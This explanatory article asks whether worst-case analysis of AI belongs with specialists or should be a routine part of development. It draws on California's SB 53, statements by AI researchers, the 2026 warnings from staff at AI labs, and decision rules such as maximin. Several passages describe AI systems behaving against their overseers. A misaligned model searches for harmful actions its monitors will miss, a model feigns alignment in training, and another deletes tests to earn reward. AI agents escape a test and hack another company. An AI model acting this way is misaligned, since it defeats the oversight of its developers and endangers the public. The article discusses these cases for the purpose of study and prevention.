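# Should worst-case analysis of AI be left to specialists or be a standing practice of AI development?

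## The question and how it arose

Worst-case analysis of artificial intelligence (AI) is the study of how badly an AI system could go wrong, how that could happen, and what would prevent it. People who build, study and regulate AI disagree about where this work belongs. Some would leave it to a small group of specialists while everyone else builds systems and learns how they behave. Others want it to be a routine part of AI development, repeated for each new system and able to change a company's plans.

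The disagreement becomes practical when a company prepares to train a stronger AI model, the trained program at the core of a product such as a chatbot. The engineers may expect the new model to write software and run experiments for days without help. Before training starts, someone has to decide who, if anyone, will study how the model could cause a disaster. The managers can assign nobody and rely on the usual tests. They can give the work to a small separate team or pay an outside institute to do it. Or they can have every group that works on the model write down the worst way its own part might fail, and delay training until someone with authority has read the answers.

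In 2026 Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, delayed the pre-training of its next model by six weeks. Pre-training is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of text. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed the delay on 30 November, while staff at Anthropic and its rival OpenAI were arguing over whether their newest models were safe to release, according to an Axios story that also ran in Ya Libnan as *AI leaders beg* (2026).

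### Terms

A tail outcome is one that people judge unlikely but far more harmful than the usual ones. The name comes from the thin end of a probability curve. A customer-service chatbot that promises the wrong refund is an ordinary failure, and a company can record thousands of them. A model that helps an amateur release a dangerous pathogen would be a tail outcome, as long as people judge it unlikely.

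"Catastrophe" has no agreed size. California's legislature had to pick one when it passed a law on advanced AI in September 2025, and the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) is unusually exact. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model will contribute materially, in a single incident, to death or serious injury for more than 50 people, or to more than one billion dollars of damage to property. The harm must also come by one of three routes:

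- The model gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- With no meaningful human oversight, it carries out a cyberattack, or does something that would count as murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

Many people who write about AI catastrophe have in mind something much larger than California's threshold of 50 people, up to the death of everyone. The whole human population is about eight orders of magnitude larger than 50, so two people can both say "catastrophe" and be discussing quite different work. California's threshold works well enough as a lower bound, and human extinction is the upper bound.

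A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. California defines the term more precisely as anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, counting both the original training and later rounds of adjustment. It classifies a frontier developer as "large" if the developer and its affiliates had combined revenue of more than $500 million in the previous calendar year. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind are the frontier developers that come up most often in the dispute.

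In the specialist model, a small, separate group does the worst-case analysis for everyone. Its members may work in a university, a charity, a government institute or an office of the company, but they do not include the engineers who build the system. Under a standing practice, a developer repeats worst-case analysis as a required part of ordinary development, and the results can change decisions. A company does not have a standing practice if it holds a single workshop on disaster after a bad news story, or if it holds one every quarter but files the notes without using them.

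Many arrangements fall between the two. A company might have a permanent team of specialists examine every new model while its engineers carry on with their own work, and agree not to release a model until it has answered the team's findings in writing. Another company might ask its engineers to propose ways their systems could fail and have outside experts judge which proposals deserve study.

California's law mixes the two approaches. A large frontier developer must publish a framework that describes, among other things, how it assesses catastrophic risk, how it uses third parties to do so, and how it reviews the assessments when deciding whether to release a model or use it extensively in-house. It must review the framework at least once a year. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from its internal use of its models,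 every three months or on another reasonable schedule. Such regular reviews and reports are typical of a standing practice, but a developer could meet all these duties with one small team and an outside contractor, and its other engineers might never hear of the work.

### Three questions

Arguments about worst-case analysis tend to run three questions together.

1. Should anyone do this work at all?
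2. How many people should do it, and should they include the people who build the systems?
3. Should the results bind decisions, so that a bad enough finding delays or stops training, internal use or release?

Whether anyone should do worst-case analysis, how many people should do it, and whether its findings should be binding are separate questions. A company might employ two analysts and let either of them halt a training run. Another might have eight hundred engineers fill in forms about possible disasters, which no manager ever reads. Showing that at least one person should study AI-assisted pandemics does not show that every engineer should. If most engineers turned out to be bad at imagining disasters, that would be a reason to leave the work to those who are good at it, but it would not settle whether those few should have a veto.

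The term "standing practice" covers both how many people do worst-case analysis and whether their results bind, since its definition includes results that can change decisions, while "specialist model" covers only the number of people. Someone who rejects a standing practice may therefore object to the number of people, the power of their findings, or both, and it helps to ask which.

California's lawmakers had to decide separately whether the results of such analysis should bind developers. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for legislators before the vote, describes the bill as a "very light-touch approach" built on transparency. The bill prescribes no specific standards but requires developers to explain whether and how they assess and manage catastrophic risks. By then it no longer included an earlier requirement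 for independent audits from 2030. The law does require a large developer to comply with the framework it has published, so a finding binds the company about as far as the company has promised it will, which could be a lot or very little.

### 2015: "a couple of bright people"

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, gave an early statement of the puzzle in May 2015. Journalists had been writing that outsiders such as Stephen Hawking and Elon Musk feared AI while real AI researchers did not. Alexander answered in a Slate Star Codex post, *AI Researchers On AI Risk*, with a list of prominent researchers who had made strong statements about extreme risk or about machines soon becoming more intelligent than people. It included Stuart Russell, co-author of a standard textbook on AI, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind.

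Alexander then turned to the sceptics and found their views hard to distinguish from the believers'. The sceptics repeatedly argued that human-level AI was nowhere near and that demands to ban AI research were foolish. Alexander agreed with both points, and wrote that the leaders of the movement concerned with AI risk did too. Forecasts did not distinguish the two camps either. In a 2014 survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom, AI researchers on average gave a 50 percent chance of human-level AI by 2040. Bostrom, one of the best-known people worried about AI risk, expected it significantly later.

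The remaining question was when to start preparing, and sceptics and believers gave almost the same answer. Both thought that "a couple of bright people" should probably begin on preliminary aspects of the problem, but that nobody should panic or try to ban research.

Alexander supported this with quotations. Yann LeCun, then head of Facebook's AI laboratory and perhaps the most vocal sceptic, had said that people needed to think about an AI uprising and design precautions even if it was "very unlikely and very far in the future". Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, another supposed sceptic, had told an interviewer that even a small chance of some of these scenarios justified time and effort.

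Alexander acknowledged that he picked the people on his list because they had spoken up, so his essay shows that eminent researchers held these views but not how many of their colleagues did. He also granted that serious differences remained over how quickly to act. Some thought the problem could wait until it became apparent. Others feared a "hard takeoff", a rise in machine ability so fast that only work done beforehand would help.

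The agreement was also more limited than the joke makes it sound. LeCun wanted ethics panels and guidelines, modeled on the bioethics panels that preceded the wide use of genetic engineering, and a panel that issues guidelines is more than a couple of bright people. Paul Torek, a reader, commented under the essay that he would like to see "more than a few smart people" on the problem, so the question of how many people should work on it was open from the start.

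Judged by funding, "a couple of bright people" was almost literally true. That August, GiveWell's *Potential risks from advanced artificial intelligence* (2015) put the annual budgets of two of the main groups, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, at about one million dollars each. Musk had recently given ten million dollars to a third group, the Future of Life Institute, to distribute to researchers. Krakovna's *What AI Researchers Say About Risks from AI* (2015), published on that institute's website, had already recommended Alexander's essay as "informative".

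### 2023: the statement on extinction

The subject reached a much wider public on 30 May 2023, when the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, alongside other dangers to whole societies such as pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among the signatories the chief executives of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, along with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two of the most cited computer scientists in the world. No leader of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had signed.

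The Center for AI Safety kept its *Statement on AI Risk* brief, according to its short preamble, because people found it difficult to voice concern about the most severe risks, and the organisers wanted those who took these risks seriously to know about one another. The signatories include Russell and Legg, from Alexander's list of believers, and Horvitz, whom the press had presented as a sceptic in 2015.

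All of these people had now said emphatically that someone should work on the problem. Their sentence left open who should do the work and whether a finding should ever stop a product. In the press release, Dan Hendrycks, the center's director, also called for guardrails and new institutions, but he specified neither. Many people disagreed with the statement. In an editorial that June, the journal *Nature* objected that talk of doomsday drew attention away from harms AI was already doing.

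### 2026: the developers' own staff

The fears of 2023 resurfaced in September 2026, this time among less senior staff. On the 8th Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, resigned from Anthropic and wrote on the social network X that the people building AI believed it "could kill us all by the end of the decade". He had worked on pre-training for three years, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's research on alignment (the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend), replied publicly that Coxon was right. *Former Anthropic Researcher Quits*, in International Business Times Australia, reports that Hubinger estimated the chance of this at more than 10 percent within the next decade and said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.

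Both men said that present models pose no threat of extinction, but they worried about successors that could improve themselves faster than people could supervise them. Coxon also told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to beat competitors, according to Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'*. He feared what the pressure to race would do later. He left after four months at the company, before any of his shares vested.

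Researchers had left AI companies with similar warnings before, but Nolan (2026) pointed out in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that this time important staff still at Anthropic endorsed the warning. Others followed. Late in September, Reuters reported on video testimonials that Palisade Research, an AI safety non-profit, had gathered from current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The Jerusalem Post ran a version of the report as *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*. In it, Neel Nanda of DeepMind puts the chance of extinction from AI at 10 percent or more and calls that figure "ridiculously high". Employees in the videos also said that their companies celebrated people who built new models more than people who urged caution, a complaint directly relevant to who would volunteer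 for worst-case work.

These are personal estimates from people who chose to speak, some of them recruited by a safety organisation, so they don't show what the typical employee thinks. Constantin (2026) reported in *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* that, outside the companies, scientists were divided over Coxon's warning and the Pentagon rejected it. For someone who puts the chance of extinction at one in ten, "tail outcome" is hardly the right term, and studying extinction starts to look like studying an ordinary large risk.

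Coxon's complaint also differed between the two companies, in line with the questions set out above. At OpenAI, he wrote, many people had "not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes", meaning that too few of them thought about the worst case. At Anthropic, by his account, people understood the stakes well but went ahead anyway because they believed that no one else would act responsibly.

By late autumn the public argument had moved to that second complaint, which had become more urgent in July when OpenAI agents (AI systems that act on their own over many steps) escaped a test and hacked the AI company Hugging Face. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* summarises a November Axios report, based on more than two dozen sources, that staff at OpenAI and Anthropic were debating whether to release their latest models, with some arguing that development should stop at once.

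Amodei's essay of 30 November discussed making results legally binding. According to Ya Libnan, he suggested that Congress consider mandatory risk assessments, independent audits, outside evaluators inside the companies, and a 60-to-90-day pause before a developer may use a new model to build the next one. He also suggested that the government have the power to block training or release. David Sacks, co-chair of the president's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture". Amodei had published the first part of his proposals eleven weeks earlier, and Axios reported that no new laws had passed since then.

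## What people mean by worst-case thinking

People use "worst-case thinking" to mean both forecasting bad outcomes and preparing for them. Evan Hubinger was forecasting when he estimated the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade. A researcher who designs a safety test on the assumption that the model will try to cheat may think cheating is unlikely but still want a test that works if it happens. An objection to one kind of worst-case thinking may not apply to the other.

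Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, tried to separate the different meanings in a 2021 post, *Worst-case thinking in AI alignment*, after noticing that he had confused two of them himself. He gives six reasons for assuming that things will go as badly as they could. Telling these reasons apart matters in practice because each calls for a different reply when someone calls a scenario far-fetched.

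### Opponents, bad odds and hard problems

Sometimes the reason to assume the worst is that something is optimising against you, meaning it is searching for ways to defeat your precautions. Suppose ten clever people check every action an AI system proposes, and the system has aims they would not approve of. It can look for a harmful action that seems harmless to all ten, and a capable system will probably find one. Such actions may be very rare among those it could take, but their rarity offers little protection because the system is searching for them, not choosing at random.

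If a critic calls the harmful action far-fetched, Shlegeris would agree that it is strange but add that a powerful process is selecting for strange actions of that kind. To refute this, the critic has to show that no such process exists, that there are no harmful actions to find, or that they are too hard to find.

This way of thinking comes from computer security, where people call it the security mindset. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), urged AI researchers to adopt it. He made the case in a fictional dialogue, MIRI's *Security Mindset and Ordinary Paranoia* (2017). Coral, a security professional in the dialogue, says that optimisation towards odd states matters more than the presence of an adversary. Software seldom gets into a very odd state by accident, but a force that selects for such states can search through possibilities that the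 designers never imagined. Coral thinks it takes new skills to build something that withstands such a search.

A different reason for pessimism is that most of the possible outcomes are bad, even though nothing is deliberately choosing a bad one. Training an AI model amounts to searching a huge range of possible models for one that scores well. Hubinger and his co-authors argued in an earlier paper that more paths through this search lead to "deceptive alignment", in which a model behaves well in training only because that serves some other aim, than to a model that reliably works toward its developers' aims. On this reasoning, if half of the models that training might find were sound, developers would have an even chance of getting a sound one.

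Here, the person making the argument denies that the worst case is far-fetched, because they think the situation really is about that bad. The two sides should argue about what share of the possible models is dangerous.

Shlegeris had confused these two reasons, which lead to different plans because a partial fix can help much more against bad odds than against a determined opponent. If a developer blocks half of the ways a misaligned model, one with aims its developers did not intend, could get through testing, the risk may hardly fall, because a model that is looking for a way through will use one of the others. If the developer instead changes the training process so that it is half as likely to produce a misaligned model, the risk halves.

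Cryptographers assume the worst for a third reason, which does not depend on how likely it is. The inventors of public-key cryptography asked how two people could communicate privately if an eavesdropper read every message they sent. They made this assumption because they wanted a solution that would also work in any less hostile situation, not because they believed someone was always listening. A method that assumed no eavesdropper would not have protected messages on a tapped line.

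AI researchers do the same when they develop a safety method assuming they will have no tools for reading a model's internal workings. They expect to have some, but they want a method that does not depend on them. So when a critic calls the assumption far-fetched, they can agree and carry on, because a solution would work whether or not the assumption held. Shlegeris says this reply works only if nobody has yet shown that the pessimistic assumption makes the problem impossible. A team that assumes every tool is broken and every colleague is a spy will probably solve nothing, so it will have no method for the easier cases either.

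### Two reasons that rest on arithmetic

Someone can also study a bad scenario because work counts for more there. Suppose the chance of avoiding a catastrophe depends on the gap between how much safety research people have done, *r*, and how hard the problem is, *d*. Suppose also that it follows a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that is steep in the middle and nearly flat at both ends:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r − d))

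The slope of this curve, p(1 − p), is the rate at which a small amount of extra research raises the chance of success. At p = 50 percent, the slope is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. At 1 percent or 99 percent, it is 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.0099. The same small amount of work therefore raises the chance of success about 25 times as much at 50 percent as at either extreme.

In *Security Mindset and the Logistic Success Curve*, Yudkowsky's second dialogue, published by MIRI, a company wants to build drones that trade goods in poor countries, but its boss takes no interest in security. The character Coral puts the odds against its success at a million to one. Good advice might improve those odds fivefold, to 200,000 to one, which would raise the chance of success from 0.0001 percent to 0.0005 percent. The same fivefold improvement in the odds would raise a 15 percent chance to about 47 percent.

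This is why a researcher who expects AI to go well might still spend her time on a scenario in which it goes badly. Suppose she expects companies to have years to test their most dangerous models, and puts the chance of disaster in that case at 1 percent. If they have only months, she puts it at 50 percent. Her work does 25 times as much good in the second case, so she should prepare for that case if she thinks it is at least 4 percent likely. If someone calls the scenario far-fetched, she can agree that it is worse than what she expects and explain that she is working where she can make the most difference.

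The argument does not favour the very worst case, though, because a researcher's work does no more good in a world where disaster is 99 percent likely than in one where it is 1 percent likely. Shlegeris accepts this, and says that people who put the chance of catastrophe above 50 percent should focus on worlds that are better than they expect. The calculation also leaves out how many people already work on each case and how hard it is to make progress there. If everyone else is already working on the 50 percent case, the next researcher may do more good on a different one.

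Small risks of failure can also add up. Shlegeris imagines a terrorist who joins the team that labels training data for an advanced AI system and poisons the data. He does not think this is very likely, but he thinks there are probably a hundred scenarios about as plausible, and a good outcome may require that none of them happens.

Suppose each of the hundred failures has a 0.1 percent chance of happening, regardless of whether any of the others happen. Each then has a 0.999 chance of not happening. The chance that none of them happens is 0.999 to the hundredth power, or about 0.905, so the chance that at least one happens is about 9.5 percent.

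Nobody would cancel a project over a one-in-a-thousand risk, but a hundred such risks add up to a chance of nearly one in ten that something goes wrong, and most people would want to do something about that. Fixing any one of the hundred failures lowers the total by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the work is worthwhile only if someone keeps going down the list. Shlegeris calls this "Murphyjitsu", after Murphy's law that whatever can go wrong will. Someone who reasons this way can agree that a particular failure probably won't happen and still think it is worth preventing, along with the others like it.

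The 9.5 percent figure depends heavily on its assumptions. If all hundred failures shared a single cause and always happened together, the chance of at least one would be only 0.1 percent. If each had a 0.01 percent chance instead of 0.1 percent, the total would be about 1 percent. Few people can tell a one-in-a-thousand chance from a one-in-ten-thousand chance by judgement alone, so the calculation gives more reason to work through the list of failures than to believe the total.

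The last reason on Shlegeris's list, which came from another researcher, Ryan Greenblatt, is that people are generally too optimistic about their plans, so it makes sense to lean the other way. Psychologists call this tendency the planning fallacy. Shlegeris gives no AI example for this reason and no reply to the objection "far-fetched", but both are easy to supply. A company might allow two weeks for safety testing before a launch, assuming the tests will find nothing serious. If someone calls a serious finding far-fetched, a colleague can ask how often the company's earlier tests went to plan. This argument rests on the company's own record, and it justifies more time for testing without showing that any particular disaster is likely.

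### Believing and choosing

Mary Phuong, who helped Shlegeris with the post, proposed reducing the list to two questions. The first is when to believe that things will go badly because they actually will. The second is when to focus your efforts on the cases where things go badly, however likely you think those cases are.

An AI system that works against its overseers, a training process that could mostly produce bad models, and a record of plans that went wrong are all reasons to expect things to go badly. The cryptographer's argument and the logistic curve are reasons to work on certain cases, but they are not evidence of how likely those cases are. A long list of small failures involves both kinds of reason. Nobody expects any one item on the list to happen, but the 9.5 percent figure is a claim about what will happen.

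Different evidence also bears on the two questions. If researchers showed that nearly all trained models are honest, a person who had believed otherwise should change her mind. But someone designing a test for dishonest models because it would also cover honest ones could continue. She would have to stop only if the test turned out to be impossible or far too expensive.

In 2015, Yann LeCun wanted precautions against an AI uprising even though he did not expect one. Much of the disagreement between sceptics and worriers is about whether to expect such a disaster, but there can be good reason to do worst-case analysis even if the worriers are completely wrong about that.

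### Deciding by the worst case

Describing the worst case does not settle what to do about it. A manager might weigh it against the benefits and go ahead, or she might decide on the worst case alone. The best-known rule for deciding that way is maximin, which is to choose the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. Applying the rule requires no probabilities, only a ranking of the outcomes from best to worst.

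The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* illustrates maximin with four numbers, where higher is better. The same numbers could equally describe a company's choice about releasing an AI model.

| | The model is sound | The model has a hidden flaw | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the release | 7 | 6 | 6 |
| Release now | 15 | 5 | 5 |

Under maximin, the company delays, because 6 is better than 5. It gives up the chance of a 15 to avoid losing one point. Suppose the managers know that the model is 99 percent likely to be sound. The expected value of an option is the sum of its results, each multiplied by its probability, which is 6.99 for delay and 14.9 for release. Release has the higher expected value unless the chance of a flaw is above about 89 percent.

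Minimax regret, another rule that doesn't use probabilities, gives the opposite answer to maximin. It compares each result with the best one the company could have had in the same situation, and the shortfall is the regret. Delaying a sound model has a regret of 8 points, while releasing a flawed one has a regret of only 1. Under this rule the company should release the model, because that keeps the largest possible regret smaller. The analyst gives the managers the same table whichever rule they use.

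If the flaw could cause a catastrophe, so that the 5 becomes −1,000, delay is still the maximin choice, but it now also has the higher expected value once the chance of a flaw exceeds about 0.8 percent. A person who multiplies harms by their probabilities therefore doesn't need maximin to take enormous harms seriously.

The economist John Harsanyi made the classic objection to maximin in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality* (1975), a review of the philosopher John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice*. He imagines a New Yorker with two job offers. One is a dull, badly paid job in New York. The other is an excellent job in Chicago, but she would have to fly there, and the plane might crash. The worst result of staying is a poor job and the worst result of going is death, so under maximin she should stay, however safe the flight and however good the Chicago job. Harsanyi adds that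 a person who took the rule seriously could never cross a street.

He objects that maximin lets a single event determine the whole decision, no matter how unlikely that event is. He grants that the rule sometimes leads to sensible choices, but says this happens only when maximising expected value would do about as well.

Rawls had never claimed that maximin was right for every decision. The philosopher Stephen Gardiner built on his defence of the rule in 2006, and listed four conditions under which it is reasonable:

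1. The people deciding cannot know the probabilities of the outcomes, or have only very shaky estimates.
2. They care relatively little about gains above the minimum that maximin guarantees them.
3. The options that maximin rejects have outcomes they cannot accept.
4. The outcomes they consider are realistic.

Gardiner's example is a choice between two gambles. In one, you either receive $100 or get shot. In the other, you either receive $50 or get a slap on the wrist. If you have no idea of the odds, the second is clearly the sensible choice, and few people would call it timid.

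It is disputed whether AI meets these conditions. In *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2024) doubts that anyone has a sound basis for saying whether the chance of AI causing horrific harm within fifty years is 10, 20, 40 or 60 percent. That would satisfy the first condition. It also weakens Harsanyi's example, since his traveller knows that crashes are rare. But Sunstein thinks such complete uncertainty is unusual in regulation, because officials can often say at least that a risk lies between 1 and 5 percent.

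The second condition is much harder for AI to meet. Sunstein thinks that removing the worst possibilities of AI altogether would mean losing extraordinary gains in money, health and safety, which people care about. If a precaution requires giving up almost nothing, everyone would take it anyway, so the rule adds little.

Steigleder, Graf Keyserlingk and Richter (2024), in *The Argument from Catastrophe in Climate Change*, raise a related problem about climate policy. Rawls imagined one decision-maker with two well-defined options, one of them safe and tolerable. Governments that want to cut emissions have to deal with many countries and unproven energy systems, and some remedies could themselves end in disaster. A worldwide ban on advanced AI has a similar problem. A short delay to one company's training run, such as the six weeks Anthropic disclosed, comes closer to meeting Gardiner's conditions,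 provided no rival uses those weeks to do something worse.

People can also give bad outcomes extra weight without going as far as maximin. *Philosophical foundations for worst-case arguments* describes two reasons for doing so. The first is that we cannot assign precise probabilities, so we should decide as if the probabilities were unfavourable. The second is that worse outcomes deserve more of our attention however precise the probabilities are. Better measurement of AI systems would weaken the first reason by making the probabilities more precise, but would not affect the second.

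### Which worst case?

The worst conceivable case is the worst one anyone can describe without contradiction, while the worst credible case is the worst one that the evidence gives us reason to take seriously. Yudkowsky and Shlegeris agree that a misaligned AI calls for worst-case thinking, but they disagree about which cases are credible. Yudkowsky gives some weight to the possibility that an AI becomes so intelligent during training that it uses unknown physics to escape an isolated computer. Shlegeris gives this less weight and thinks a dangerous model would more likely wait for its developer to connect it to the internet, which the developer will want to do anyway to make money.

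Almost all defenders of precaution want a minimum standard that a threat must pass before it counts as a reason to act. Hopster (2021), in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle*, collects several names for this standard, including the philosopher Henry Shue's "anti-paranoia requirement". Once a threat has passed it, a larger possible harm needs less evidence to justify action, which some people sum up as "big bang, low bar". Hopster argues that the fear that 5G phone networks will ruin the health of millions has no credible scientific basis. It therefore fails the minimum standard, and the size of the imagined harm cannot make up for the lack of evidence.

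The minimum is much harder to set. Hopster gives the example of a climate model that puts the chance that the West Antarctic ice sheet starts to collapse by 2050 at 18 percent. The model may be wrong, and it is not obvious how to combine the 18 percent with that doubt. AI developers have the same difficulty when a test suggests that a model is very unlikely to help someone make a weapon, but nobody is sure how good the test is.

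New evidence can also change which scenarios count as credible. Before OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a sceptic could have dismissed such an attack as far-fetched. A company that lists the credible cases once and never updates the list will therefore miss cases like this.

Tobias Baumann, who writes about preventing extreme suffering, uses the similar term "worst-case AI safety" differently. In *An introduction to worst-case AI safety*, he uses it to mean technical work to prevent outcomes with suffering on an astronomical scale, which he calls s-risks. An AI system might cause such suffering as a means to some other end, or two powerful systems might threaten each other with it and then carry out the threats. Human extinction is not necessarily the worst case in this sense, because a future without people could contain much less suffering than some futures with them.

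Baumann's subject also differs from alignment, because an AI system that does what its users want could still cause vast suffering, for instance in a conflict with another system. He wants safeguards for when alignment fails, so that the failure is at least "benign", and further safeguards for when it succeeds. One safeguard he suggests for an aligned AI is a surrogate goal, a harmless extra aim that would draw an opponent's threats away from what its users value. He thinks alignment and worst-case safety are complementary, and that people who care most about preventing suffering will favour worst-case safety. Most of the company staff and lawmakers in the present dispute use "worst-case analysis" much more broadly, to include ordinary mass-casualty accidents.

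### Specialist work and ordinary habit

The term *security mindset* originally described a habit. Bruce Schneier, a computer security expert, wrote that good security professionals cannot walk into a shop without noticing how they might steal from it. LessWrong, an online forum where many AI safety researchers post, quotes him in its entry on the term. Schneier's example is SmartWater, a liquid with a unique identifier that owners paint on their valuables to prove ownership. His first thought was that he could paint it on someone else's valuables and then call the police.

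An engineer can have the same reflex about AI. If a model earns a reward whenever its code passes a set of tests, she might wonder whether it could earn the reward by deleting the tests. That question requires knowing how the reward works, which the people who built it know best, but it doesn't require a theory of superintelligence. Insiders also know most about the hundred small failures. An outside analyst may never learn that a contractor can edit training labels without a second person checking them, while the engineer who runs the labelling system sees it every day. Allowing for over-optimistic plans takes even less training, since it mostly requires a record of how earlier projects went.

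Showing that a system has no serious holes left is much harder than finding one. LessWrong's entry separates the two tasks. A person looking for flaws can stop after finding one, but a person arguing that a system is secure needs an argument with as few assumptions as possible, each almost certain, because a single wrong one can ruin the conclusion. This is specialist work when the system must be secure against an AI that may be searching for gaps. So is estimating what share of the models a training process might produce are deceptive, which takes research into how training works.

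Yudkowsky goes further and treats the full security mindset as a rare talent, separate from intelligence and programming skill. In MIRI's second dialogue, Coral says that a careful amateur can protect a simple system by looking up standard methods, but that no such methods exist for a new kind of system. For a project such as a new secure operating system, she wants three experienced security professionals working full-time with high authority, including one co-founder, because an outsider would have to win an argument over every precaution.

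Coral's evidence that the talent is rare is weak. She points out that the internet would be far more secure if all clever programmers had it. But she also explains that companies ship insecure products because they are behind schedule, so deadlines could explain much of the insecurity even if the talent were common. Her point about authority is stronger, because a brilliant adviser cannot fix a design if the boss can ignore her. Calling in a specialist is therefore not enough to achieve the specialist model, since Coral wants her experts inside the project with power over it.

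It takes specialists to invent methods for the hardest case, but not to use them. Few programmers could have devised public-key cryptography, though many now rely on it. Baumann's work on threats between AI systems is for specialists, at least for now, because it draws on bargaining theory that most engineers have never studied. The logistic curve matters mainly to people who choose or fund research projects, and gives little guidance to an engineer who maintains a single system.

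Expertise in worst-case analysis does not settle whether to follow maximin. An analyst can tell a company how bad a failure might be and how unreliable the estimates are. The people who have the authority to delay a release, and who are accountable for the decision, should judge how much the company and the public would lose by waiting and whether both can accept that loss.

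## The argument that someone must attend to unlikely catastrophes

Before anyone can weigh a worst-case finding, somebody has to decide that looking for one is worth the trouble. The usual reason for looking rests on expected loss, which is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. A very unlikely harm can have a large expected loss if it is big enough. Step by step, the argument goes like this:

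1. Advanced AI could do enormous harm.
2. The probability that it will do so is not negligible.
3. By studying how the harm could come about, people can make it less likely or less severe.
4. The study is cheap compared with the expected loss it would prevent.
5. Therefore someone should do it.

Few people dispute that the harm could be very large. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* rejects the idea that AI threatens human survival, but grants that AI could contribute to millions of deaths, for example if a country built a flawed system into its nuclear forces. Such a system would not have to be clever. In *Can We Properly Prepare for the Risks of Superintelligent AI?*, Ariel Conn's (2017) set of interviews with AI researchers and philosophers, the computer scientist Dan Weld says he thinks the immediate danger depends less on a system's intelligence than on what it has the power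 to do. He compares Knight Capital's trading program, which lost $440 million in 45 minutes, with DeepMind's AlphaGo, a much more intelligent program that plays the board game Go and could not hurt anyone.

The other three premises need more defence.

### How unlikely is unlikely enough to ignore?

In *Big bang, low bar* (2024), the Cambridge philosopher Huw Price offers the title as a slogan for the rule that the worse a possible failure would be, the less likely it has to be before anyone can safely ignore it. He was replying to the 2023 *Nature* editorial. He thinks educated people forget the rule partly because it has no catchy name, whereas everyone knows that correlation is not causation.

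Price uses commercial aviation to illustrate how little risk people should accept from an AI that could wipe out humanity. Airlines operate about 100,000 flights a day, and he assumes about three serious accidents a year, or roughly one per 10 million flights. He suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk.

The expected loss helps explain why he calls it an upper bound. A 1 in 10 million chance of killing 8 billion people is an expected loss of 800 deaths. That figure is an average over many repetitions of a gamble in which almost always no one dies and otherwise everyone does, and after a loss no one would be left to repeat it. For a flight with 150 people on board, the same odds of an accident that kills them all give an expected loss of 0.000015 deaths. To get the expected loss from AI down to that level, its developers would need to bring the chance of extinction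 below about one in 500 trillion.

Nobody can measure a probability that small, or one in 10 million for that matter, so developers can't use the yardstick to decide whether AI is safe enough. It also doesn't specify what corresponds to a flight, which could be one training run, one model or one year of the whole industry, and the total risk people accept depends on the choice. The yardstick is more useful as a challenge to someone who says the risk deserves no study. That person claims to know that the probability is extremely low, and Price can fairly ask how they know.

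### What it costs to be wrong

Price draws the reasoning behind his slogan from *Rejecting the Ideal of Value-Free Science*, by the philosopher of science Heather Douglas, who compares an emergency room with a criminal court. Doctors treat many people for possible heart attacks who turn out to be fine, because sending home someone who is having one would be much worse. Courts let some guilty people go to avoid convicting the innocent. Doctors and judges may be equally unsure, but they demand different amounts of evidence because their mistakes have different consequences.

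*Inductive Risk and Values in Science* (Douglas 2000) applies this to research on dioxins, a group of toxic pollutants. Scientists who give a chemical to laboratory animals have to choose how large a difference in cancer rates between dosed and undosed animals will count as a real effect. A stricter standard raises fewer false alarms but misses more real effects. Scientists can reduce both errors only with a better test, such as one that uses more animals. For a given test, their choice of standard therefore depends on which error they think is worse.

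A developer has to make the same kind of choice when it tests whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Somebody must pick the score at which the company treats the model as potentially dangerous. If missing a dangerous model could lead to a million deaths and a false alarm would add two weeks of testing, the company should pick a low score and accept many false alarms.

None of this makes the danger more likely. Douglas agrees with the earlier philosopher Carl Hempel that value judgements are not evidence for or against a hypothesis, but they do affect how sure someone should be before acting on it. Similarly, Price's low bar is for deciding whether to spend time on a risk, and someone can decide to do so while still thinking that the disaster probably won't happen. The bar for cancelling a product should be higher, because a false alarm would then waste far more than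 a few weeks of an analyst's time.

### Fat tails

How much rare disasters matter depends on how losses are distributed. A distribution of losses has a fat tail if rare, very large events make up much of the total expected loss. Among a thousand adults, the tallest person has almost no effect on the average height, but the richest may have a large effect on the average wealth, because wealth has a fat tail and height has a thin one. Mathematicians use stricter definitions, and a common one requires the probability of ever larger losses to fall towards zero more slowly than an exponential curve.

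The standard example is the Pareto distribution. If *m* is the smallest loss that counts, the probability that a loss exceeds some larger amount *x* is

P(loss > x) = (m / x)^a

The exponent *a* sets how fat the tail is. A loss twice as large is eight times less likely to be exceeded when *a* is 3, but only about 2.3 times less likely when *a* is 1.2.

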